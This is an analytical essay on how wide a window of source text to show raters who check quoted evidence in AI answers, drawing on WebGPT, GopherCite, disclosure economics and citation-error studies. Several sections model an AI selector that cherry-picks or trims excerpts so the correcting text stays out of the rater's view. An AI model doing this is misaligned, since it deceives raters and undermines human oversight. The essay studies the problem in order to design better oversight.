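# How Much Surrounding Context to Show Raters Around Quoted Evidence

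## Quoted evidence and the text shown around it

Many AI systems that answer questions attach an excerpt, a passage copied from a source, to each claim so that a person can check the claim without reading the whole source. That person, the rater, judges whether an answer is correct or supported, often so that a developer can train the next version of the system on those verdicts. The rater may see only the excerpt, or also the rest of its sentence, its paragraph, or its whole section. The window is all the source text the rater sees, including the excerpt, and anyone who designs a rating task has to decide how wide to make it.

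The amount of text shown around a quotation matters because even an exact quotation can mislead. In 1995, advertisements for the film *Se7en* quoted a critic's phrase, "a small masterpiece". The critic was describing the opening credits, and gave the film itself a B minus. One more line of the review would have shown readers that the quotation was misleading.

### Why answers come with quotations

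In 2021 DeepMind published a language model called Gopher. When asked how many times Lake Placid had hosted the Winter Olympics, it listed 1932, 1936 and 1980. It made up the 1936 date, but a reader couldn't tell that from the answer. A later version, GopherCite, answered "two" and quoted a sentence from Wikipedia naming 1932 and 1980. In *GopherCite*, DeepMind's public account of the system, Menick, Trebacz and colleagues (2022) compare the two answers to argue for quotation, since a reader can check the second in seconds. Geoffrey Irving, who worked on GopherCite, said in a podcast interview, AXRP's *Preparing for Debate AI with Geoffrey Irving* (2022), that showing a person only the answer to a factual question and asking them to judge it "is stupid".

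OpenAI had reached the same design a few months earlier with WebGPT, a version of its GPT-3 model that searched the web through a text-only browser. The model could issue a command to quote a passage, and if the software found those words on the current page, it saved them with the page's title and domain name. The model later composed its answer from these extracts. Contractors then compared pairs of answers. They judged whether each claim was supported, meaning that a reliable reference backed it or that it was common knowledge, but they were not required to research the facts themselves. Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) argued in *WebGPT* that support is easier to judge than truth, and that it is easier to write an unambiguous procedure for judging it, so raters agree more often. One comparison still took about ten minutes on average, and two contractors agreed about 73% of the time.

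GopherCite showed raters even less. The system passed a question to Google Search, read as much as it could of the pages that came back (up to about 4,000 tokens, or word fragments, at a time), and produced a short claim, a page title and a single quotation. The rater saw the claim in one box and the title and quotation in another, with no link to the page. Raters were to use no outside tools and to mark an answer as supported only if the evidence convinced them that all of it was true, according to *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (Menick, Trebacz and colleagues, 2022). If two answers were both good, raters were to prefer the one with less to read, such as one with shorter evidence.

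GopherCite showed raters only the quoted excerpt and a title, though the model was given far more of the page. The reward model, a second network trained to predict which answers raters prefer, also received only the excerpt and title, because the team wanted it to judge the same material as the raters. From this material alone, raters found the system's answers both plausible and supported 80% of the time on a set of factual questions people had typed into Google, and 67% of the time on a set of requests for explanations from Reddit.

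### What the designers said about selective quotation

Nakano and colleagues conceded that their procedure rewards a model for cherry-picking references that raters will find convincing, even if they don't fairly reflect the evidence. They thought they saw early signs of this in WebGPT's tendency to accept the assumptions in a question, and they expected more capable models to make it worse. Menick and colleagues reported that their models could pick misleading evidence "even from authoritative corpora". Both papers suggest debate as a remedy, where two advocates argue for opposing answers before a rater, so each has a reason to produce quotations the other left out. Irving told AXRP that there was "no sense in which one quote is enough". His team had built a system with one quotation to study that ability by itself, and planned to add multiple quotations and hostile replies later.

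Much of what worried Menick and colleagues would not appear in any window around the quote, however wide. Their example of cherry-picking is a study that sounds convincing to someone who does not know that several other teams failed to replicate it. The failed replications are in other papers, so a rater could read the whole quoted study without learning of them. A wider window helps only when the correcting text, the words that would reverse or weaken the rater's verdict, is in the same source as the excerpt.

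Even when the surrounding context is shown, the rater has to act on it. When Menick and colleagues tried GopherCite on TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to elicit popular falsehoods, raters marked 59.3% of the answers plausible and supported. A separate check of the same answers against trusted ones found only 22.2% both truthful and informative. One question asked what drinking Red Bull gives you. GopherCite answered "wings" and quoted a passage that identifies the phrase as the company's slogan. Another asked what firemen do to houses containing controversial books. GopherCite answered "burn them", and the title above the quotation was *Fahrenheit 451*, a novel. In both cases, raters marked the answer as supported even though the correcting text was already on the screen. Their comments suggest they knew the claims were not literally true, so the problem was probably that their instructions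 and training had not dealt with fiction or slogans, which more context would not have fixed.

### What a verified quotation guarantees

A verified quotation is an excerpt that software has matched word for word against the source. While GopherCite's model was writing a quotation, the system blocked every next token that would not continue a run of text in the retrieved pages. WebGPT compared the finished quotation with the page, ignoring capitals and spacing. With either check, the rater knows that the words occur in the source in that order, which is useful because language models do invent quotations. The match does not establish that the words mean in the source what they seem to mean on their own.

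A verbatim quotation may still not support the claim it is attached to. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable by Construction*, asked fourteen language models to answer clinical questions from medical guidelines and to back every claim with a verbatim quotation. Most models attached one to more than 90% of their claims. An AI judge (a language model given the rater's task) then saw only the question, the claim and the quotations. Claude Opus 5 had verified quotations for 98.0% of its claims, but the judge found 37.1% fully supported. Citing a real page without quoting it guarantees even less. *Verified Misguidance* (Seo, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) describes claims that appear in the cited page but lose a critical qualifier or change direction in the answer, although most of the unfaithful citations in the study were fabrications.

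### One passage through three windows

The passage below is invented. It is a complete section, headed "Street lighting and collisions", from a report by a traffic engineer named Pettifer.

> Brighter lamps make a road safer. Drivers see people on foot sooner and brake earlier. The council should relight the ring road before next winter.
>
> The council's records do not show that the new lamps reduced collisions on Mill Road. On Station Road the new lamps cut collisions by a third. That figure covers a single winter, though, and the speed limit came down in the same month, so the lamps may not have caused the drop.
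>
> Most of the forty residents I asked felt safer walking home. I spoke to them at the bus station on two evenings in March.
>
> The argument for brighter lamps at the start of this section is the one their manufacturer made to the council. I do not accept it. Drivers go faster on a well-lit road, and the extra speed cancels the benefit of seeing people sooner.

An AI system could take four excerpts from it, each of which would pass a word-for-word check.

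| Claim in the answer | Excerpt | What went wrong | Narrowest window that exposes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The new lamps reduced collisions on Mill Road. | "the new lamps reduced collisions on Mill Road" | Lost negation | Sentence |
| The new lamps cut collisions on Station Road by a third. | "On Station Road the new lamps cut collisions by a third." | Lost hedge | Paragraph |
| Pettifer believes that brighter lamps make a road safer. | "Brighter lamps make a road safer." | Misattribution | Section |
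| The town's residents feel safer walking home. | "Most of the forty residents I asked felt safer walking home." | Claim goes beyond the excerpt | None needed |

The Mill Road excerpt omits the first seven words of its sentence, which include "do not", so showing the full sentence is enough to reveal the negation. But some checks would accept a quotation that looks like a full sentence and still omits the negation. Zhang and colleagues accept a quotation with an ellipsis in the middle, and some of the example quotations that Menick and colleagues wrote to teach Gopher the format contain one. Unless another rule limits what an ellipsis may replace, "The council's records [...] show that the new lamps reduced collisions on Mill Road" would count as a match, even though the ellipsis replaces "do not".

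The Station Road excerpt is already a whole sentence, so a sentence window adds nothing. Pettifer qualifies the figure in the next sentence. A rater who sees the whole paragraph learns that the figure rests on one winter and that the speed limit also changed.

The third error is misattribution, which presents a statement as the view of someone who only reported, quoted or rejected it. Here even the full paragraph misleads, because all of it reads like Pettifer's own recommendation. The disavowal comes three paragraphs later. A rater shown only the 6-word window or the 25-word paragraph would miss it. The rater needs all 141 words of the section, and real sections are usually much longer.

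The excerpt for the claim about residents, by contrast, represents the source fairly, and nothing elsewhere in the section changes its meaning. The answer is wrong because it treats most of forty people at a bus station as the whole town. Zhang and colleagues call this "scope inflation", and use "strength inflation" for claims that, for example, make a recommendation stronger than it was in the source. *How Are Citations Wrong?* (2026), a study of citations in scientific papers, defines an incorrect citation by the same comparison between the citing sentence and the passage meant to justify it. A rater who makes this comparison can reject the claim immediately. A wider window won't help a rater who misses the mismatch, because the surrounding text has nothing that corrects the claim.

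A narrow window can make a rater too harsh as well as too trusting, since the surrounding text may support a claim that the quotation alone does not. In one of the clinical answers, Claude Opus 5 advised low-dose aspirin from the twelfth week of pregnancy and attached a quotation that gave the dose but not the week. Zhang and colleagues had an AI judge search the guideline sections the models had read for such missing details. When claims the judge could complete this way were counted as supported, the share of Claude Opus 5's claims that were fully supported rose from 37.1% to 85.1%.

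The invented passage was designed to contain one error for each width. In a real text, a negation could be two pages away from the quotation, or a disavowal could follow it after just a comma. Studies of real texts are needed to measure how often the correcting words fall within a given distance.

### Three questions about width

The first is what raters catch with a wider window. The table shows which window *exposes* an error, meaning that the correcting text is somewhere on the screen. Only experiments with readers can settle whether raters notice that text and change their verdicts, and the Red Bull answer is a reason not to assume that they do.

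The second is the time it takes to read the extra text. A rater with more to read may skim or judge fewer answers. Daniel Filan, who interviewed Irving for AXRP, raised the extreme case in which raters look carefully through all the search results. The developer would learn more from their ratings, but each rating would take much longer. Irving accepted this trade-off but also wanted designs that improve the rater's judgement without taking more time, for instance by having a model point out the one thing in a given case that most needs checking.

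The selector, the person or AI system that chooses which excerpt the rater sees, can adapt to the amount of context shown. Suppose it is trying to get raters to approve the claim that brighter lamps make roads safer. If raters see only excerpts, the lines about Mill Road, Station Road and lamps in general will all work. A sentence window makes the Mill Road line unusable and a paragraph window does the same to the Station Road line, but the selector can still use the line about lamps in general. If raters see whole sections, it can look for a report that disavows the quoted line only in a later chapter.

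This can happen without any intent to deceive. GopherCite could draft up to 64 answers to a question and show the one that its reward model scored highest. On the Google questions, this raised the share of plausible and supported answers from about 50% to 80% for one version of the model, so the effect was presumably mostly good. But the score depended only on what a rater would see. A misleading excerpt could score as well as a fair one if the text that corrected it was just out of view. With a wider window, the same could happen when the correcting text is farther from the excerpt.

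The same problem remains when the selector supplies the context. The extraction prompt in *Attribution Gradients* (2025), a system for examining the evidence behind AI answers, asks a language model for verbatim passages, typically one sentence long but longer where essential context would otherwise be lost. This is sensible when the model is cooperative, but it leaves the choice of what counts as essential to the model, which a fixed-width window does not.

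## A simple model of window length, reading time and selective quotation

Simple arithmetic shows how the goals of catching errors, saving time and resisting a selector conflict. The first case is an excerpt that misleads by accident. Let F(w) be the chance that the correcting text falls inside a window of w words and, if it does, let r(w) be the chance that the rater notices it and changes the verdict. The rater catches the error with probability F(w) × r(w).

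F(w) never decreases as the window grows, because a wider window contains every narrower one around the same excerpt. It may never reach 1, since some corrections, such as failed replications, are in other documents.

r(w) is harder to predict. A little context may raise it, because a phrase like "that figure" makes no sense without the sentence before. After that it probably falls. The word "not" is one of fifteen in Pettifer's sentence about Mill Road, and would be one of a thousand in a window of that size. A rater facing a full page may skim it, or may read a disavowal three paragraphs away without connecting it to the excerpt.

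### What the extra words cost

Suppose each item takes t0 + L(w)/v seconds. Here t0 is the fixed time for reading the claim and recording a verdict, L(w) is the number of words on display, and v is the reading speed in words per second. If a share p of the items is misleading, the number of errors caught per hour is

3,600 × p × F(w) × r(w) / (t0 + L(w)/v).

The next table uses invented inputs, with t0 at 10 seconds, v at 4 words per second and p at one in ten. It also keeps r at 1 for every width, which favors the long window. The last column assumes that raters judge all the fair items correctly.

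| Window | F(w) | Seconds per item | Items per hour | Errors caught per hour | Errors missed per hour | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 words | 0.3 | 16.25 | 221 | 6.6 | 15.5 | 93% |
| 150 words | 0.8 | 47.5 | 76 | 6.1 | 1.5 | 98% |
| 1,000 words | 0.95 | 260 | 14 | 1.3 | 0.07 | 99.5% |

With the shortest window, raters catch the most errors per hour but give the least accurate verdicts. This suits a developer who is collecting examples of misquotation and wants as many per hour as possible. Misses matter more if the developer is training a model on every verdict, because raters with the 25-word window approve more than two misleading answers for each one they catch.

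The 25-word window's narrow lead also depends on the fixed time, t0. If t0 is above 12.5 seconds, the 150-word window catches more per hour. WebGPT's contractors took about ten minutes over each comparison. If t0 were that long, reading more context would add proportionally less to the total time, and 150 words would yield 0.45 catches an hour, 1,000 words 0.40 and 25 words 0.18.

The assumed reading speed is close to the published average. Brysbaert (2019), in *How many words do we read per minute*, pooled 190 studies with 18,573 participants and found that adults silently read English non-fiction at an average of 238 words a minute, almost exactly 4 a second. Most adults read between 175 and 300 words a minute. But those studies measured reading for comprehension or pleasure. Brysbaert excluded proofreading and tests in which people look for a word that doesn't fit, which are closer to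 what a rater does when looking for a dropped negation. In one such test, the Minnesota Speed of Reading test, students marked the awkward word in each paragraph of college-level text and averaged 154 words a minute in 1928 and 130 in 1978. At 130 words a minute, the catches per hour fall to 5.0, 3.6 and 0.7, and the proportional drop is largest for the long window.

Raters could read faster to make up the time, but r would probably fall. Brysbaert describes an experiment in which the reading researcher Ronald Carver showed people 100-word passages at speeds from about 80 to 500 words a minute and found that they understood less as the speed rose. With the invented values of F, if raters notice every correction in 150 words, they have to notice at least 84% of those in 1,000 words for the longer window to catch as large a share of errors.

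### A selector with several passages to choose from

Suppose a selector wants a rater to approve a claim that the source does not support. The source contains m passages that would each convince the rater if the correcting text stayed out of view. If each passage's correcting text falls inside the window with probability F(w), independently of the others, then all m do so with probability F(w)^m. The selector can therefore find at least one passage whose correcting text is outside the window with probability 1 − F(w)^m.

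| Usable passages (m) | 25 words | 150 words | 1,000 words |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 20% | 5% |
| 3 | 97% | 49% | 14% |
| 10 | nearly 100% | 89% | 40% |
| 30 | nearly 100% | 99.9% | 79% |

When the selector has ten passages to try (m = 10), a 150-word window that exposes 80% of accidental errors exposes only 11% of deliberate ones. The 25-word window also loses its advantage in errors caught per hour once selectors exploit it. Assuming that a selector with no safe passage quotes an unsafe one anyway, and that the rater catches it, raters at m = 10 catch almost no errors an hour with the 25-word window, 0.81 with the 150-word window and 0.83 with the 1,000-word window.

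Inattention also does more harm if the selector can predict it. Suppose raters notice 60% of the corrections inside a 1,000-word window. If their lapses are random, they still catch about 36% of the errors from a selector with ten passages to choose from. If the selector can predict which corrections raters will overlook, it needs only one passage whose correction is out of view or will be missed, and raters catch just 0.4% of the errors. A reward model like GopherCite's could plausibly learn which corrections raters tend to overlook.

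The independence assumption carries a lot of weight here. Keep the average F at 0.8 and m at 10, and consider three other ways in which the corrections could fall:

- All ten passages share the same fate, perhaps because each comes with the same standard caveat. The selector then succeeds 20% of the time, as if it had one passage.
- Half the sources put every correction next to the passage it corrects, and in the other half each correction falls inside the window with chance 0.6. The selector succeeds 50% of the time.
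- In every source, exactly eight of the ten passages have their correction inside the window. The selector always succeeds.

So the true figure could be higher or lower than 89%. The selector's task is harder than the formula implies when careful authors repeat their caveats, and easier when an author states a caveat once, far from most of the passages it governs. The value of m is just as uncertain, and it grows with the number of pages the system can search.

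A selector can also change what it claims, which the formula leaves out. *Public Persuasion with Endogenous Fact-Checking* (2025) models a sender who designs a public message for many receivers, each of whom can verify it with some effort. When verification gets easier, the sender's best message becomes less informative, because receivers are more likely to check strong claims. The sender in that model designs its evidence, whereas a selector can only choose from existing sentences. Still, if raters see wide windows, a selector might come to prefer quotations so vague that nothing nearby contradicts them.

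### Who picks the window

The formula assumes that the designer fixes the width and that the selector knows it before choosing. If the selector sets the width, it can end the window just before the correcting text. *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces* (Jiang, 2019) analyses a similar choice, in which a sender sees a sequence of good and bad signals, reveals it from the beginning, and stops wherever it likes. The receiver takes unexpected disclosures at face value, and the sender reveals the whole sequence whenever that is optimal for it. In equilibrium, the sender reveals at least up to the last point where good signals outnumber bad ones by the most. If the sequence is good, good, bad, good, bad, bad, the sender reveals at least the first four signals, including the bad one in third place. A selector quoting text has more to gain from a well-placed cut, because a single "not" can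 cancel a whole paragraph, while a bad signal in this model cancels only one good signal.

Another option is to vary the window length at random. Suppose the rater sees 150 words around nine excerpts in ten and 1,000 words around the tenth, and the selector knows these odds but not which excerpts get the long window. With ten usable passages, the selector still finds one that is safe at both lengths 40% of the time. Otherwise, it usually finds one that is safe only at 150 words, which the rater catches when the long window appears, one time in ten. The overall catch rate rises from 11% to 16%, but the average item takes longer to read, so catches per hour barely change.

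The benefit would have to come from deterrence. A selector whose excerpt is safe only at 150 words gets approval nine times in ten, so it does better by dropping the claim only if the penalty for a caught misquotation is more than nine times the reward for an approval.

A rater who can widen the window when an excerpt looks suspicious spends the extra time where it seems most useful. This works to the extent that misleading excerpts look suspicious. The clipped Mill Road quotation might, but the Station Road one is less likely to because it is a complete, confidently worded sentence. A selector that expects raters to open the context only when something looks odd has a reason to favour excerpts like the Station Road one.

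### What the economics of disclosure adds

Economists have studied this conflict for decades in what Paul Milgrom called persuasion games. An informed party shows true evidence to a decision-maker and leaves out whatever it likes. The evidence usually consists of separate facts whose meanings don't depend on one another. Misquotation breaks that assumption, so the theorems are more useful for analysing which passages are quoted than for analysing the text around them.

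A sceptical reader can sometimes force full disclosure. *Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) models a salesman who has N facts about a product and can conceal any of them but cannot lie. If the buyer can detect that a fact is missing, the buyer assumes the worst about it, so the salesman reports anything better than the worst. In equilibrium, he conceals nothing that matters to the purchase.

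Raters could apply this reasoning within a sentence. When a quotation starts halfway through a sentence, raters can see that words are missing. If they always assume the missing words are damaging, an honest system has a reason to include them. The argument is weaker for text outside the sentence, because every quotation leaves out almost all of its source, so raters can't infer anything from the omission.

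Milgrom's other result fits a rater's position more closely. If the buyer can take in only k of the N facts, there is an equilibrium in which the salesman shows the k most favourable, and the buyer assumes that the rest are no better than the worst one shown. The proof requires the facts to be independent draws from a common distribution in which better facts point to better quality. The buyer also has to know N, but a rater seldom knows how many passages the system passed over. *Inference from Selectively Disclosed Data* (2022) finds that reported data become harder to interpret when the receiver cannot verify how much data the sender saw or whether any is missing.

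Even people who know N are not sceptical enough. Farina, Fréchette and colleagues (2026), in *The Selective Disclosure of Evidence*, tested a version of Milgrom's model on 414 students. A sender knew whether an urn was red or yellow, drew N balls from it, and showed up to K of them to a receiver, who then guessed how likely the urn was to be red. The higher the guess, the more the sender earned. Balls marked A made up 45% of the red urn and 10% of the yellow one. When the sender had drawn one ball and showed an A, receivers put the chance of red at 0.82 on average, which is correct. When the sender had drawn fifty balls and showed an A, receivers still put it at 0.64. Fifty draws from the yellow urn almost always include an A, so a sender who always shows the best ball reveals almost nothing by showing one. Some senders were more honest than that, but even allowing for them, receivers lowered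 their guesses by only about two-thirds as much as they should have.

Farina and colleagues also varied how many balls the selector could show. They measured how closely an ideal reader's guess would track the colour of the urn, on a scale where 1 is perfect. With ten balls drawn, increasing the limit from one ball to three raised the score from 0.43 to 0.82. With fifty drawn, the same change raised it only from 0.38 to 0.39. Showing more balls added almost nothing when the selector had many to choose from. A fixed window differs because the selector chooses where the window goes but not each of the surrounding words.

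Full disclosure also requires an audience that understands what it is shown. Fishman and Hagerty (2003) found that a firm may not disclose information voluntarily if too few customers would understand it, and that requiring disclosure can then help customers. This is an argument for a compulsory window when raters cannot tell which omissions should worry them.

Restricting the choice of evidence can work as well as showing more of it. *The Optimal Amount of Discretion to Allow in Disclosure* (Fishman and Hagerty, 1990) studies an informed party who can prove some of what it knows but not all of it. In some circumstances, limiting what this party may choose to disclose makes the disclosure more informative. In the window model, such a rule reduces m. If a system may quote only from a paper's abstract and conclusion, and this cuts the usable passages from ten to three, the selector's chance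 of success with a 150-word window drops from 89% to 49%. Keeping all ten passages and showing a 1,000-word window lowers it to 40%, so the rule achieves most of the same reduction without giving the rater more to read. But the rule may exclude the best evidence for a true claim.

When a reader has time to check only part of the evidence, the rule for choosing that part matters. *On Optimal Rules of Persuasion* (Glazer and Rubinstein, 2004) models a speaker who knows two facts and wants a request accepted whatever they are. The listener can check only one fact, and the speaker knows the listener's rule in advance. In one example, each fact is a number drawn evenly between 0 and 1, and the listener should accept if the two numbers add up to at least 1. If the listener always checks the same number and accepts when it is at least one half, the decision is wrong a quarter of the time. If the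 speaker chooses which number to show and the listener accepts when it is at least two-thirds, the decision is wrong a sixth of the time, and no rule does better. An interested party's choice of evidence can therefore be useful to a reader who requires strong enough evidence.

A different part of Glazer and Rubinstein's analysis fits quotations better. Suppose an excerpt is fair only if neither the page before it nor the page after it contains correcting text, and the rater has time to read only one of the two. An inequality they prove implies that three chances add up to at least 1 under any rule: the chance of a wrong verdict on a fair excerpt, on one corrected only by the page before, and on one corrected only by the page after. A rater who always reads the page after never catches an excerpt corrected only by the page before, while a rater who tosses a coin to choose the page catches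 each kind of corrected excerpt half the time.

The two rules do equally well if both kinds of misleading excerpt are equally common, as they might be by accident. The coin is clearly better against a selector that knows the rule and can look for excerpts that the unread page corrects. The inequality assumes that the listener reads the checked part perfectly and follows the announced rule. Real documents also have more than two parts, and some of the paper's conclusions about when a fixed rule is good enough fail with just three parts.

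Selection can help the reader. *Strategic Sample Selection* (Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2021) compares the highest results from a large sample with the same number picked at random. If each result is the truth plus noise from a normal (bell-shaped) distribution, the selected results are more informative. The best of ten normal draws is inflated, but its standard deviation is only about 59% of a single draw's, and a reader who knows it is the best of ten can subtract the expected inflation. With exponential noise, which has a longer upper tail, selection makes the results less informative.

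These theorems assume independent draws and a known type of noise, and in the main case the reader also knows the size of the original sample. In the 2018 working version of *Strategic Sample Selection*, uncertainty about that size tends to hurt the reader, though selected results can still be more useful to the reader than random ones. Little of this applies to misquotation. A rater cannot correct for a missing "not" by subtracting its average effect, because some excerpts have a "not" nearby that reverses their meaning and others do not. The theorems apply better to honest selection among whole passages, as when GopherCite's reward model picked the best of many drafts.

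A debate adds a second selector with the opposite aim, so the rater's estimate depends on how the rules divide attention between the two sides. Cao and Sun (2026), in *Strategic Disclosure and the Design of Attention*, give an example in which a fifth of all findings have the value 9 and the rest have the value 4, for a true average of 5. One advocate wants the reader's estimate to be high, the other wants it to be low, and the reader averages the findings on display. If each finding carries a fixed share of attention, which an advocate loses by withholding that finding, the reader ends up seeing 20% nines and 80% fours and estimates 5. If each advocate can instead move its whole share of attention onto its favourite findings, the reader sees equal weights of nines and fours and estimates 6.5. A debate that gives each side the same number of words to quote, and lets it use them on any passages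 it likes, resembles the second case.

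## Where the correcting words lie: studies of texts and citations

The model above used invented values of F(w), the chance that the correcting text falls within a window of w words. None of the studies below measured F for misleading quotations, but several measured something close to it, such as how far an author's criticism lies from the sentence it applies to. Others counted how often citations misstate their sources. For each kind of error, it is useful to know the narrowest window that exposes it, which is often the excerpt itself.

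### Errors the excerpt already exposes

Zhang and colleagues had fourteen models answer clinical questions with verbatim quotations, and counted a claim as strictly supported if its quotations backed every point in it. Among claims with at least one verified quotation, strict support ranged from 33.8% for Kimi K3 to 79.0% for GPT-5 mini. Of the 7,049 such claims, 3,147 lacked full support, and 2,725 of those (87%) added a detail that was missing from the quotation. For instance, GLM-5.2 gave the doses of two statins and said that they can cut LDL cholesterol by at least 50%. Its quotation listed the drugs as preferred for high-risk patients, but contained neither the doses nor the percentage.

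Another 293 claims strengthened the quotation's recommendation, 115 widened the group it applied to, and 12 presented an association as a cause. Only two contradicted their quotations.

A rater can spot all of these by comparing the claim with the excerpt. More context can still show that a claim is right when its quotation leaves out some of the support. Across all fourteen models, the AI judge searched the guideline sections and found support for 2,453 of the claims with additions, or about nine in ten. The study gives no distances, so the missing detail might have been one line from the quotation or several pages away.

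Having models quote more fully may take less effort than showing raters a wide window. When Zhang and colleagues told the models to quote support for every point of a claim, strict support rose for most models. The rater then reads a longer excerpt chosen for its relevance, rather than a short one with whatever text surrounds it.

However, the study's judge scored support without seeing any of the text around the quotations, so it would have accepted a quotation that the next sentence retracted. GPT-5 mini's 79.0% is the share of claims that appear supported by the quotations alone, and some of them might not seem so with more context.

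*How Are Citations Wrong?* sorts misrepresentation in scientific papers more finely. It labels 1,453 pairs, each made of a citing sentence and a passage from the cited paper, as correct or as one of nine kinds of error. Four of these matter most for the choice of window:

| Error | What the citing sentence does | Could a wider window help? |
|---|---|---|
| Opposite | Reverses the finding | No, the passage already contradicts it |
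| Over-generalization | Turns a result about Twitter, say, into one about all social media | No, the passage already shows the narrower scope |
| Partial evidence | Adds something that the passage can't settle | Yes, the rest of the source may confirm or refute it |
| No evidence | Makes a claim that nothing in the cited paper supports | No, though reading the whole paper would confirm the absence |

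The dataset contains 92 reversals and 431 citations with no evidence, but most of its errors were made by deliberately distorting correct citations, so these counts don't show how often such errors occur naturally. Eight language models that were given only the two texts usually distinguished correct citations from incorrect ones. Their F1 scores, which penalise both missed errors and false alarms, were all above 89 out of 100.

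One of the paper's real examples has a measured error rate. A 2011 study of 220 papers reported that they used between 1 and 96 focus groups each, and it recommended no particular number. Another paper then cited it as recommending three. The study's researchers later checked 205 articles that referred to their work and found that 50.7% had turned its description into a recommendation. A rater who saw an excerpt that included the range could have caught this, because the excerpt contains no recommendation.

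The broadest estimate of how often papers misstate their sources comes from medicine. Baethge and Jergas (2025), in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of quotation inaccuracy in medicine*, pooled 46 studies covering about 32,000 quotations, which they define as claims credited to a reference, whether or not they repeat the source's words. They estimate that 16.9% of quotations contain an error, with major errors in 8.0% and minor ones in 7.8%. The studies varied so much that a new one could plausibly find an error rate anywhere from 5% to 46%.

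The quotation error rate has not improved since the 1980s. *Quotation accuracy in medical journal articles* (Jergas and Baethge, 2015) put it at 25.4%, and the newer review's figure of 16.9% is lower because of a change in counting. Many of the studies reported how many references they had checked but not how many quotations, so the newer review estimates the missing number. With the same adjustment, the studies in the 2015 review give 17.0%. Studies that needed no adjustment give 21.5%.

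In a typical major error, the source does not support the claim at all. One early study found papers that said immediate memory is intact in Korsakoff's syndrome and cited sources that never mentioned the condition. No excerpt from those sources, however long, would contain a correction. The error would still be hard to hide if a system had to quote its source, because the passage shown to the rater would be about something else. A typical minor error changes "42 abscesses in 40 patients" to 42 patients, and quoting those five words is enough to expose it.

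### The rest of the sentence

Trimming or rewording the original sentence can also distort a quotation. Song, Song and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting Contextomized Quotes in News Headlines by Contrastive Learning*, studied this in Korean news. They sampled 2,000 articles with quotations in the headline and the body, and dropped those where the body contained the headline's exact words. Of the remaining 1,600, the headline changed the speaker's meaning in 814 (51%) and only the wording in the other 786.

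One headline quoted a financial expert as saying, "A debt crisis, like Greece, is on the horizon". In the article, the expert said that the country might end up like Greece if it did not maintain its fiscal health. The headline dropped both the condition and the "might".

A word-for-word check would reject all 814 of these, so the 51% shows what such a check can prevent and is not an error rate for verified quotations. Song and colleagues left out exact matches because software can find them without any training, so they did not examine whether those were misleading. Some could have been. For example, "we may end up like Greece" is, in English translation, a verbatim extract from the expert's sentence. It would pass the check but omit the condition in the first half of that sentence, which a rater shown the full sentence would see.

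Trimming a quotation can also be fair. The classifier Song and colleagues trained tended to misjudge headlines that combined several remarks, such as "Prison-like conditions... Poor food", where the speaker had made both complaints in separate sentences. A ban on ellipses would exclude this headline as well as quotations that use an ellipsis to hide a "not".

### The next few sentences

Some of the best evidence on distance comes from work on how scientists criticise one another. In *Context-Enhanced Citation Sentiment Detection*, Athar and Teufel (2012) examined 1,741 citations of 20 papers in computational linguistics. Athar read the four sentences on either side of each citation and marked every sentence that referred to the cited paper as positive, negative or neutral.

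The share of citations judged negative rose from 5% with the citing sentence alone to 17% with the surrounding sentences included. The neutral share fell from 87% to 73%, and the positive share rose only from 8% to 11%. Athar and Teufel attribute this to authors softening their criticism by opening with something polite or neutral and listing the faults afterwards. An AI system that quoted only the citing sentence as evidence of the author's opinion would therefore miss most of the criticism, even though the quotation would be accurate.

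Lauscher, Ko and colleagues (2021), in *MultiCite*, also studied citations in this field, but asked how many sentences a reader needs to read to tell why one paper cites another, such as to give background or to borrow a method. Trained graduate students marked the sentences that revealed the purpose of 12,653 citations. The table compares the two studies, using the 352 critical sentences that Athar marked and the 3,313 citations in MultiCite's test set.

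| Text shown | Critical sentences included | Citations whose purpose needs no more sentences than this |
|---|---|---|
| Citing sentence | 24% | 84% |
| One more sentence | 59% | 94% |
| Two more | 73% | 98% |
| Three more | 83% | 99% |
| Four more | 91% | not reported |

The extra sentences in the criticism column all come after the citation. Those in the other column could come before or after it and need not be adjacent, so a fixed window would do somewhat worse than the percentages suggest. The longest passage MultiCite's annotators needed was 14 sentences. The papers they annotated discuss the cited work in many places, so long passages may have been more common than usual.

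The gap between the columns shows that it is risky to take F from whichever study is at hand. One sentence is usually enough to show what a citation is for, but it contains only a quarter of the criticism. The location of correcting text is probably more like that of criticism, at least where authors have a social reason to keep it away from the sentence that names a colleague.

Criticism also tends to come after the citation. Of the 266 critical sentences outside the citing sentences, 236 came later and 30 came earlier. This matters when raters have time for only a few extra sentences. Adding one sentence on each side of the citing sentence brings the share of critical sentences shown to 61%, while adding the next two brings it to 73%. With four extra sentences, the share is 78% if they are split evenly and 91% if they all come after. Centring the window on the excerpt may therefore use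 half the extra reading time on the less useful side.

It is uncertain how much criticism lies outside a four-sentence window. For a companion paper, *Detection of Implicit Citations for Sentiment Detection* (Athar and Teufel, 2012), Athar marked whole papers and found 368 critical sentences, compared with 352 in the first study. That would leave almost none outside the window. But the companion paper also reports that only "more than 60%" of opinionated citations fall inside the window, which is hard to reconcile with those counts. The 91% in the table is therefore best read as an upper limit. Athar was also the only annotator in both studies.

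Lauscher and colleagues tested whether extra sentences helped a language model, too. They trained SciBERT, a small model built for scientific text, to identify the purposes of a citation, and counted an answer as correct only if it included every correct purpose and no others. For citations that needed two sentences, accuracy was 28% when the model was given one sentence, 39% with three and 25% with nine. Across all citations, accuracy fell from 62% with one sentence to 46% with nine, but was 66% when the model was given exactly the sentences the annotators had marked.

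The two-sentence citations follow much the same pattern as the product of F and r in the model above. A little context supplies what was missing, but more of it makes the relevant words harder to pick out. SciBERT is far weaker than a current AI judge and isn't a person, so the shape of the curve is more informative than the numbers.

### Sentences that make no sense alone

A simpler reason many sentences fail alone is that the reader cannot tell what they refer to. Choi, Palomaki and colleagues (2021), in *Decontextualization*, measured this by asking annotators to rewrite Wikipedia sentences to stand alone. Each rewritten sentence had to make sense without context and be true in exactly the same circumstances as the original in its context. For example, "Their best result thus far was reaching the 2018 final" became a sentence about the Croatia national football team in the FIFA World Cup.

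Of the 11,290 sentences in the training data, 31% needed no change and 60% needed edits. Annotators judged the other 9% impossible to rewrite with small edits, often because they belonged to a story or depended heavily on the few sentences before them. These judgements were fairly subjective. Annotators agreed 85% of the time on whether a sentence could be rewritten, but since nearly nine in ten could be, much of that agreement could have been chance.

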